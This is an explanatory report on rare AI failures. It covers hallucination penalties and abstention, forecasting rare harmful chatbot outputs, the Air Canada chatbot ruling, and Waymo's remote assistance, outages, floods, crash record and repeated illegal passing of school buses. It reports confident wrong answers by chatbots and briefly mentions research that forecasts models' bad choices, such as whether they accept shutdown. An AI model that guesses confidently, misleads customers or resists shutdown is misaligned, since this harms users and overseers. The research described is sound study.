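The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust. When they told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess because only correct answers counted, its abstentions fell from 63.2 to 1.5 per cent, and its accuracy rose to 21.8 per cent, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2 per cent under the same instruction. GPT-5-mini had scored lower than o4-mini on the ordinary test because it was more cautious, not because it knew less.

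The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this method reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71 to 61 per cent, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it raised the model's score from 43 to 52. When the researchers stated the penalty in the question, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tried. Without it, all four models answered too readily and scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though their instructions included the penalty.

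### Results in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, tests factual recall in business, law, health, software and other fields. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent. Its net score of 46 implies that it gets about 22 per cent of the questions wrong and gives a partial answer or none to about 10 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon's published scores imply that it gets about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong, and gives a partial answer or none to about 37 per cent. Which model is better depends on the penalty:

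| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 90% | 18 | −130 |

The models' answers are held fixed in the table. Fable 5.1 might abstain more if told that each mistake would lose it 9 points, as the models in the SimpleQA experiment did.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all of a model's responses that are not fully correct. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, and Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11 per cent. Fable 5.1's figures imply a rate of about 69 per cent, which means that when it fails to give the correct answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of abstaining. Because the rate excludes fully correct answers, it does not mean that 69 per cent of all Fable 5.1's answers are false.

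These figures don't measure how often chatbots are wrong in everyday use. The October version dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the previous version. Memorising the published questions probably didn't raise scores much, because across 86 models the average scores on published and secret questions differed by only 0.2 points.

### What search changes

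A model that can search can answer a question about a fact it rarely saw in training if it finds one page that contains the fact and reads it correctly. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that giving models relevant documents made their accuracy depend less on the training data. Links to sources also make the answers easier for users to check.

A model that can search still needs to abstain sometimes. OpenAI points out that some questions have no available answer, however well a model searches or reasons. If nobody has published a person's birthday, a search will not find it, and a model that always answers will have to guess. A search can also find an outdated policy or a page about someone else with the same name. The answer is then wrong, but the cited source may make the user less likely to doubt it.

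### Failures that small tests miss

Suppose a chatbot has a fault that occurs once in ten million replies. A test of 100,000 replies has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, but the fault would occur about 100 times in a billion replies. If the test found no failures, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000, which would allow up to about 30,000 failures in a billion replies.

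Real tests are often smaller. Test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare facts, says that current evaluation practices obscure rare failures and make it harder to hold anyone accountable for them.

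Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast such failures. A chatbot's reply to a query varies from one attempt to the next, so a query that has produced only safe replies may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. The researchers measure that chance for every query in a test set. On a suitable scale, the highest chances tend to lie on a straight line, so the researchers fit a line to the top ten and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

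In effect, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the highest risk by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a harmful reply, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the method predicts a chance of about 10⁻²·⁷, or one in 460, for the riskiest of 10,000 queries, and one in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000. A developer could make this prediction without having observed any harmful replies.

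The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time. Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other ways of giving the same information.

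The method assumes that future queries will be the same kind as those in the test. Attackers may change their approach, as the Go program's opponents did, and ordinary users may find new uses for a chatbot. Jones and colleagues also tested increases of at most a thousandfold in the number of queries, far less than the increase from a typical test set to billions of queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how a long tail can make such forecasts wrong. If a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test, the fitted line describes only the other prompts. The researchers also tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low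 by a factor of about 60.

Their remedy is to train the model so that its riskiest prompts fall closer to the forecast's line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, the training reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst failures less likely. So far they have shown this only in models of up to eight billion parameters.

Another approach deliberately makes rare outputs common. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) sample from a distorted version of the model that favours unusual text, then correct for the distortion to estimate how often the original model would produce such text. They demonstrated the method by estimating how often a tiny model trained on children's stories would write something very hard to read. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately producing many severe failures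 may be dangerous, even during a test.

These methods require someone to specify the failure in advance. A developer can look for instructions for making chlorine gas, but is unlikely to think of looking for a false statement about one airline's refund policy.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

Air Canada's website chatbot answered customers without supervision and gave wrong information about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death. A 2024 ruling held the airline liable for the discount, even though its standard policy did not allow it. According to Actuaries Digital, such ticket policies are slightly obscure, and the chatbot was probably not tested on them extensively.

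The ruling matters for abstention because it made the company, which could have prevented the mistake, pay for it. Suppose a correct answer saves an airline $5 of staff time and a wrong one costs it $600. The penalty is 120 times the reward, so the chatbot should answer only if it is more than 99.2 per cent likely to be right and otherwise pass the question to a person. If customers had to bear the $600, the airline would save money by letting the chatbot answer nearly everything. Accuracy tests give developers the same incentive to let chatbots guess.

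An airline can protect customers without relying on the chatbot's confidence. It can send every question about refunds and special fares to staff, or have the chatbot show the text of the policy instead of summarising it. Both options make the chatbot less convenient, but they protect customers even when the chatbot would have given a wrong answer with high confidence.

The risk is greater if a model acts instead of answering. A wrong answer does no harm until someone relies on it, so that person has a chance to notice the mistake. If the model buys a ticket itself, the money may be gone before anyone checks. Long tasks also give the model more chances to fail. A model that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, with independent errors and no corrections, will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only about 90 per cent of the time.

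Jones and colleagues also tried to forecast a model's bad choices. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the model multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept changes that would temporarily shut it down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it does in more open-ended situations.

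Operators can replace some of the protection that a human reader provides. They can require approval before a purchase, cap the amount a model may spend or allow only reversible actions. A $50 cap limits the loss from a misread fare rule to $50 per purchase, but it doesn't stop the model from emailing a confidential file to the wrong person.

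## Waymo's driverless taxis: limits, remote help and crash record

Unlike most chatbot mistakes, a car's mistake can injure someone within a second, and roads are Brooks's standard example of an open world. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, nevertheless runs a large driverless taxi service. It limits where and when the cars drive, and remote workers help when a car can't work out what to do.

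When Waymo launched in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September 2026, it was operating in 13 US metropolitan areas. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. By October the fleet had roughly 4,000 cars, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report that the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

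### Where and when the cars may drive

The simplest limit is that Waymo's taxis operate only in certain areas. Bloomberg's figures for 12 of these areas add up to about 3,900 square kilometres, roughly the size of Rhode Island. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has to approve the operating domain, and a Waymo filing shows that the domain expanded in November 2025 to cover more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento.

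Waymo makes a detailed map of each area before it opens the service. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* explains that the map is an extra input alongside the cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Because the map already shows the fixed layout of the road, the car's computer can devote its processing to what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. A separate onboard system checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo also uses a slower model that interprets images and language, for scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. Waymo accepts that nobody can find every edge case on the road.

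Waymo drives mainly on ordinary streets. It also carried passengers on freeways in several cities until November 2026, when it took its cars off all freeways after California restricted the company over repeated failures around construction zones.

Weather is harder to map, so Waymo monitors forecasts, official alerts and live conditions, and suspends the service when they look too dangerous. Its published crash statistics come from five areas that get no appreciable snow, so they are a poor guide to winter driving in a snowy city like Denver.

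### Stopping and asking for help

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars generally stop and request remote assistance when they can't determine how to proceed. Unlike a stuck Roomba, a stopped car can cause a crash.

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles drove round it, but after more than two minutes a fifth swerved into the path of a pickup truck, which went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two passengers complained of back pain, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*.

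Waymo describes remote assistance as a way for the car to get extra information in challenging or uncommon situations, and says an independent audit found that its programme follows good industry practice. Koopman thinks "phone a friend" understates the assistants' role. He considers them part of the driver, and thinks no robotaxi service is currently viable without them outside very tight operating limits. He gives four conditions for the arrangement to be safe.

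The car has to request help when it needs it. Koopman says this problem is far from solved because learned systems tend to be overconfident in edge cases.

The helper then has to understand the scene. Live video may not show whether a pedestrian on the ground tripped or was struck, whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, or what is under its tyres. The helper may need to review what happened before the call.

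Remote helpers also need enough time and control to act. Koopman estimates that a helper may need tens of seconds to understand a complicated situation. A car at 40 miles per hour covers nearly 1,200 feet in 20 seconds, so remote help is useful only if the car can wait somewhere safe. Some companies may also forbid staff to move a car remotely, so a helper who knows what to do may be unable to do it.

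Finally, the helper has to be right. If a car can't determine whether a light is red and the helper wrongly says it is green, the car has no good way to detect the mistake before entering the junction.

The arrangement works only if all four conditions hold. If each held independently in 95 per cent of cases, it would work in about 81 per cent.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but the car sometimes asks a person to confirm before it crosses. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But so many requests arrived at once that the people answering them fell behind. The waiting cars added to the congestion,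 and Waymo suspended the service.

The city held a hearing in March 2026. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. That number may count some cars more than once, because nine months later Bloomberg still put the San Francisco fleet at only "more than 1,200". Someone had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire.

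Waymo says its confirmation requests dated from its early days and had worked in smaller outages. A simple calculation shows how the same system can break down in a large one. Suppose each of 1,000 cars normally needs help once an hour, and each request takes a helper one minute. On average about 17 helpers are busy, so a staff of 30 is ample. If a power failure makes each moving car need help every six minutes, 1,000 moving cars would make 167 requests a minute, but 30 helpers can answer only 30. Stopped cars accumulate until only 180 are still moving, which is few enough for the helpers to keep up with new requests. The other 820 are stuck waiting for help, for about 27 minutes at a time.

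On an ordinary day, cars run into trouble for unrelated reasons, so the number of requests for remote help stays fairly steady and a company can plan its staffing. But a power cut gives every car the same problem at once. The numbers in the example are invented. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars or say when it would increase its capacity.

More staff would not have solved everything. Remote help depends on a connection, and the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports. According to a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others. Helpers may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

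Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". That fits his four conditions. The cars asked for help, but the helpers could not answer in time. Waymo's account does not suggest that the helpers misunderstood the lights or gave bad answers. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake.

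Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. It also gave its emergency hotline staff more training and began sorting problems by urgency. Fewer requests for remote help mean shorter queues, but also that people check fewer of the cars' decisions. The effect on safety depends on how often the helpers used to correct the cars.

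The change did not address every cause of mass stalls. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, crowds, traffic and unexpected road closures trapped about a dozen Waymos near the Golden Gate Bridge. Some stood still so long that their batteries ran out, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026).

### Floods inside the permitted area

Conditions inside a fixed service area can change from one hour to the next. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water, slowed down and drove in. The flood carried the car into Salado Creek, as Texas Public Radio (2026) reports, but nobody was hurt.

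Waymo recalled all 3,791 cars that had the software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, Waymo narrowed the operating domain on the day of the accident as an interim remedy. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This reduced the chance that a car would encounter deep water, but a better response to the water itself was still in development.

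This kind of restriction works only if someone knows about the hazard before the car reaches it. On 20 May, a storm flooded parts of Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert. AJC (2026), the site of the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, describes a trip by one of its staff, whose Waymo got stuck in water three times. By her account, a customer service agent twice reversed the car out. Her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. AJC asked Waymo what a car would do if a burst water main flooded the road, which no weather forecast would predict, but Waymo did not answer.

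Waymo had already stopped service in San Antonio, and it then suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* argues that floods are not edge cases because they are ordinary weather. By Koopman's definition, whether they are edge cases depends on the training data. The recall filing leaves the cause blank. The car detected the water, so it may have misjudged the depth, or its software may have had the wrong response to water that deep. More pictures of floods would help the car judge depth but would not necessarily correct its response.

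The problem returned on 18 November, when heavy rain flooded streets across the Bay Area. One Waymo temporarily blocked a flooded junction in San Francisco and another sat disabled on Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m., after the streets had begun to flood. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) notes that forecasters expected the region's coming El Niño winter could be a record one.

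### The crash record

These failures are conspicuous, but they do not tell us how often the cars hurt people. Waymo publishes figures for 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published figures give or imply these approximate counts:

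| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash involving a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The Waymo counts include crashes that other people caused. They come from reports that companies must file with the regulator, and outside researchers can download the data. The human figures come from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates are generally higher in dense areas.

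Many minor crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes are missing from the records and raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo does not apply this correction to the serious-injury and airbag figures.

The human drivers in the comparison group include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, as well as people in old cars with fewer safety features. The comparison therefore shows what happens when Waymos replace typical traffic, not whether they drive better than a careful, sober person in a new car. In an insurance study that Waymo did with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer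 cars explain little of the gap. Waymo has no similar comparison with sober drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

According to Hubbard, Waymo's cars also carried no passengers for nearly half of their recent miles in California, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. But empty cars can't explain the drop in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo adds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as injury crashes.

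Other gaps are harder to assess. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. It also leaves out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo. The human records have the same exclusion, but it may favour a car whose typical mistake is to stop in a bad place. The US 101 crash would probably not count even if it had happened on an ordinary street. Crash rates also do not include delays to ambulances.

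The human injury-crash rate would have to be overstated more than fivefold to erase the difference, and none of these objections could account for an error near that size. An outside review by the newsletter Understanding AI also supports Waymo's figures. It examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 more, someone hit a stopped Waymo from another direction or ran into a moving one. When the Waymo had made a mistake, it was almost always excessive caution, such as stopping where it shouldn't. The review relied on Waymo's own descriptions of the crashes, which may be biased in the car's favour. The pattern also fits Waymo's statistics, in which rear-end injury crashes were 48 per cent below the expected number, one of the smallest improvements for any crash type.

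Waymo argues that its crash rate would be higher if its cars could not handle the difficult situations that people meet in a lifetime of driving. This is fair evidence against the view that edge cases make machine-learned drivers useless. But the low rate was achieved by a system that also includes maps, pauses for bad weather and remote staff, so it does not show how the software would perform without them on a snowy mountain road.

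### What the record shows about deaths

Serious crashes are rare enough that even 271 million miles leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose fatal crashes occur at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is then about e^(−rn). The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. Americans were then dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would need

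3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death.

Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, and its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a crash involving a stationary Waymo killed someone in San Francisco, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-9724* (2025). NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it slowed to turn right in Tempe, Arizona. He fell into the road, where a passing car struck him and drove off, according to *Data*, an article from a Tucson news site. A third person died in Dallas in August 2026, after the period that Waymo's figures cover, when another car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, as CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports.

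None of these accounts suggests that the Waymo caused the death. A fair comparison with the human rate of 1.09 should still include these deaths, because that rate includes every road death, whoever was to blame.

If we count the two crashes up to June 2026, the rule of three no longer applies. With two events, the 3 becomes 6.3, and the upper limit is

6.3 ÷ 271.3 million miles ≈ 2.3 per 100 million miles

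This upper limit is about twice the human rate. The best estimate is below the human rate, at 0.74 per 100 million miles, based on two crashes in 271.3 million miles. The data are consistent with Waymo being much safer than human drivers or considerably more dangerous. To bring the upper limit down to 1.09, Waymo would have needed about 580 million miles with no third fatal crash. With the Dallas crash included, it would have needed about 710 million, counting miles in its newer cities.

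No crashes remain if we exclude those that Waymo did not cause, and the upper limit is then 1.11 per 100 million miles. Even this generous count does not quite meet Kalra and Paddock's standard.

The benchmark is also rough, because it counts deaths, while the Waymo figure counts cars involved in fatal crashes. A two-car collision that kills one person adds one to the benchmark's count but would add two to a count of cars, so the mismatch makes Waymo look worse. The benchmark also includes freeways and country roads, which Waymo's figures leave out. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistical test of fatal crashes.

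The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had about 58. The upper limit for three events is about 7.8, still 87 per cent below the human figure. The numbers are too small to show that deaths fell by as much. Waymo's rates by city imply that two of the three crashes were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix, whose service area includes Tempe, so the two fatal crashes are probably among them.

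Under the rule of three, a kind of accident that has never happened in 271.3 million miles could still happen as often as once every 90 million miles, or about 11 times a year in a fleet that drove a billion miles a year. Even that limit is uncertain, because Waymo's total combines many software versions, and new cities bring roads and weather that the old miles did not include.

### Repeated failures behind a good average

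A good average can hide a situation that a car repeatedly gets wrong, as in Mobileye's example of the fallen motorcyclist. Suppose Waymo's cars mishandled one particular situation once every 100,000 miles, and one in 1,000 of these mistakes caused an injury crash. Over 271.3 million miles, they would make about 2,700 mistakes but cause only about three injury crashes. The injury crash rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles, and the reduction compared with human drivers would still be 82 per cent.

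Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses, and on one day in May 2026 seven of them drove into freeway lanes with active construction, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Such events may cause no injuries for a long time, but Koopman objects to treating them as harmless, because a company can't count on staying lucky as its fleet grows.

Human drivers share some mistakes, but if one driver misreads a barrier, the next will probably read it correctly. Cars that run the same software are likely to misread it in the same way, so a single gap in training can cause the same fault in thousands of cars. A successful fix can reach all of them within days, but Koopman warns that retraining does not always remove the fault.

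## Waymo and stopped school buses: whether more training fixes a rare failure

When a school bus flashes its red lights and swings out its stop arm, a hinged stop sign, every US state requires other drivers to stop and wait. In 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin, and kept doing so after the company announced a fix. Developers usually respond to an edge case by collecting more examples and retraining. Outsiders can rarely tell how well a fix worked, but in this case cameras on the buses recorded the violations.

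### The violations and the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a bus that was letting children off. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and along its left side, past the extended stop arm. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only that incident, but the regulator thought there had very likely been others, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

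Atlanta's schools reported six cases between May and 11 November, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, had more cases. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024.

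Waymo's own monitoring had also detected the problem, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and traced them to a software release dated 20 August, which had reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. All the affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November.

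On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the Austin district that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November that they now knew of 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, 2025). Five had happened after Waymo's letter. In one, a car passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars that did not yet have the updates, because the rollout lasted until 17 November.

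The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo refused to suspend the service but filed a recall of 3,067 cars on 10 December. The recall required no further work, because every car already had the November update. Austin had recorded a 20th violation by 5 December. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that this violation happened after the fix.

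### The borrowed buses and what followed

In early December, the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for tests. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. For four hours, district staff did whatever Waymo's team asked. Waymo later said it had collected data on various light patterns and conditions during the session.

More violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January brought the district's count to 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The December cases are weak evidence against retraining, because software trained on the new footage had probably not reached the fleet by then. Even the urgent November fix took 18 days from the decision to reach the last car. In January, Waymo said only that it was reviewing what it had learned.

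Waymo also said that its performance had materially improved since the update. Austin counted five more violations between 20 November and mid-January, which included about five weeks of school. At the old rate, those weeks would have averaged seven or eight violations, but five or fewer would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The count is therefore consistent with an improvement but too small to establish one.

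The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, opened its own inquiry on 23 January (Education Week, 2026). It later added a 25 March incident in which a Waymo passed an Austin bus while children were boarding, according to Talk 1370.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which investigates whether a recall remedy was adequate. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy on 17 November 2025. NHTSA gave no total, but Austin and Atlanta had reported about 22 violations by that date, so if its total includes those, more than 22 others followed. The rate of violations may still have fallen, because the period after the remedy was longer and the fleet was growing.

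*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, reports that Waymo told Reuters it had received no citations since March 2026. Austin has cameras on every bus, so the lack of citations is useful evidence. There are roughly 20 weeks of term between late March and early November, and the 2025 rate would have produced about 30 violations in that time. By the rule of three, no violations in 20 weeks means a rate below 3/20, or 0.15 a week, which is a tenth of the 2025 rate. This calculation assumes that every filmed violation leads to a citation and that the cars still meet stopped buses as often as before.

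If so, Waymo largely solved the problem in Austin about six months after the first case it knew of. It attributes this to "significant improvements" in the cars' behaviour, which could have come from retraining, new rules, better instructions for remote staff or a combination of these.

### Why the first fix fell short

According to Waymo, the fault came from a bad interaction between two parts of the software. One part moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. The other predicts what other road users intend to do. After the August release changed the second part, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The November update stopped the software from prioritizing moving out of the bus's way over staying still.

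That explanation does not involve missing training data, and the remedy sounds more like a change of priorities than retraining. If the explanation is correct, the failure of the first fix is little evidence of whether more examples would have helped.

However, Waymo's explanation cannot account for every violation. Atlanta's first case was in May, three months before the release that Waymo blames. Waymo also describes cars that stopped or were stopping and then set off again, but Koopman writes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many of the videos show cars that did not visibly stop or even slow down. Kris Hafezizadeh, the Austin district's transport director, described both kinds of behaviour. The cars probably had more than one fault, and the November update may have fixed only one.

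The violation on 12 January had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The worker's answer failed Koopman's condition that the helper has to be right. Better training of the car's software might have made the question unnecessary, but it would not have corrected the worker's answer. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the finding, because the NTSB's report is preliminary and does not yet determine a probable cause.

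Older driving systems use separate modules to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path, while an end-to-end system uses one learned model to turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. Koopman had predicted that end-to-end systems would drive better in ordinary conditions but be "unruly" when engineers tried to clean up edge cases. He suggests that the school bus failures may be an example.

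The idea is plausible, though Koopman presents it as speculation and says that Waymo has been cagey about its software. Engineers can often find and change the faulty part of a modular system, but in an end-to-end system the parameters that control behaviour around buses also control everything else. New bus examples may be too few to change that behaviour, or may change the car's behaviour elsewhere, such as making it stop for parked buses. The recall report is some evidence against the idea, since it describes a distinct prediction method and a distinct feature for priority vehicles.

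Koopman's comparison with human drivers also needs adjusting for mileage. He divides Waymo's 24 violations in Austin by its 200 cars there to get 12 per cent, compared with roughly 1 per cent for human drivers. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 cars imply that each robotaxi drives 1,000 miles a week, over four times the American average for a private car. Per mile, his figures put Waymo's violation rate at about three times that of human drivers. His stronger point is about learning, since about 98 per cent of the people ticketed in Austin that semester did not get a second ticket, while Waymo's fleet kept repeating the violation for months.

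### Searching the logs for rare scenes

A company with a large fleet can search its own recordings for examples instead of borrowing buses. Xu and colleagues used this method to build a public data set called WOD-E2E. Their filters and reviewers kept about 0.03 per cent of the driving they searched. The data set contains 4,021 scenes of 20 seconds each, split into 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing.

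The search starts from labels that software has attached to the recordings, such as the position and likely movement of each nearby vehicle. Simple rules then pick out events such as an oncoming car that cuts across the Waymo's path or a cyclist who loses control. For the "Spotlight" category, Google's Gemini model searches for scenes containing unusual objects. The method takes little effort, but it can miss an event that the software labelled incorrectly.

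In the test, a model receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent movements and an instruction to go left, right or straight. It plans the car's path for the next five seconds. Since several paths may be acceptable, human raters choose three for each scene and score them. A path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for each major fault, such as driving dangerously, reacting slowly or breaking the law, and 1 for each minor fault, such as braking needlessly.

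A model's plan earns the full rating of a path if it stays close enough to it. Five seconds ahead, at speeds above about 25 miles per hour, "close enough" means within 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres forwards or backwards. If the plan is off by d times the allowed distance, and d is greater than 1, then

score = rating × 0.1^(d − 1)

A plan that is 20 per cent outside the limit of a perfect path therefore scores 6.3. The model's score is its best against any of the three paths, averaged over the positions at three and five seconds, with a minimum of 4. An average of 8 is less impressive than it sounds, because even a plan to turn right when all three paths turn left scores 4, and a path that breaks a traffic law but has no other fault scores 8.

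The data set provides a small direct test of retraining. Xu and colleagues began with a simple driving model based on Gemini, which scored 7.14 on a similar set of rare scenes. Training it on the WOD-E2E scenes raised the score to 7.22, adding more cameras raised it to 7.30, and having the model produce several plans and choose one raised it to 7.39. The rare examples helped, but no more than the extra cameras did. However, the training set had only two thousand scenes, and a company could collect far more.

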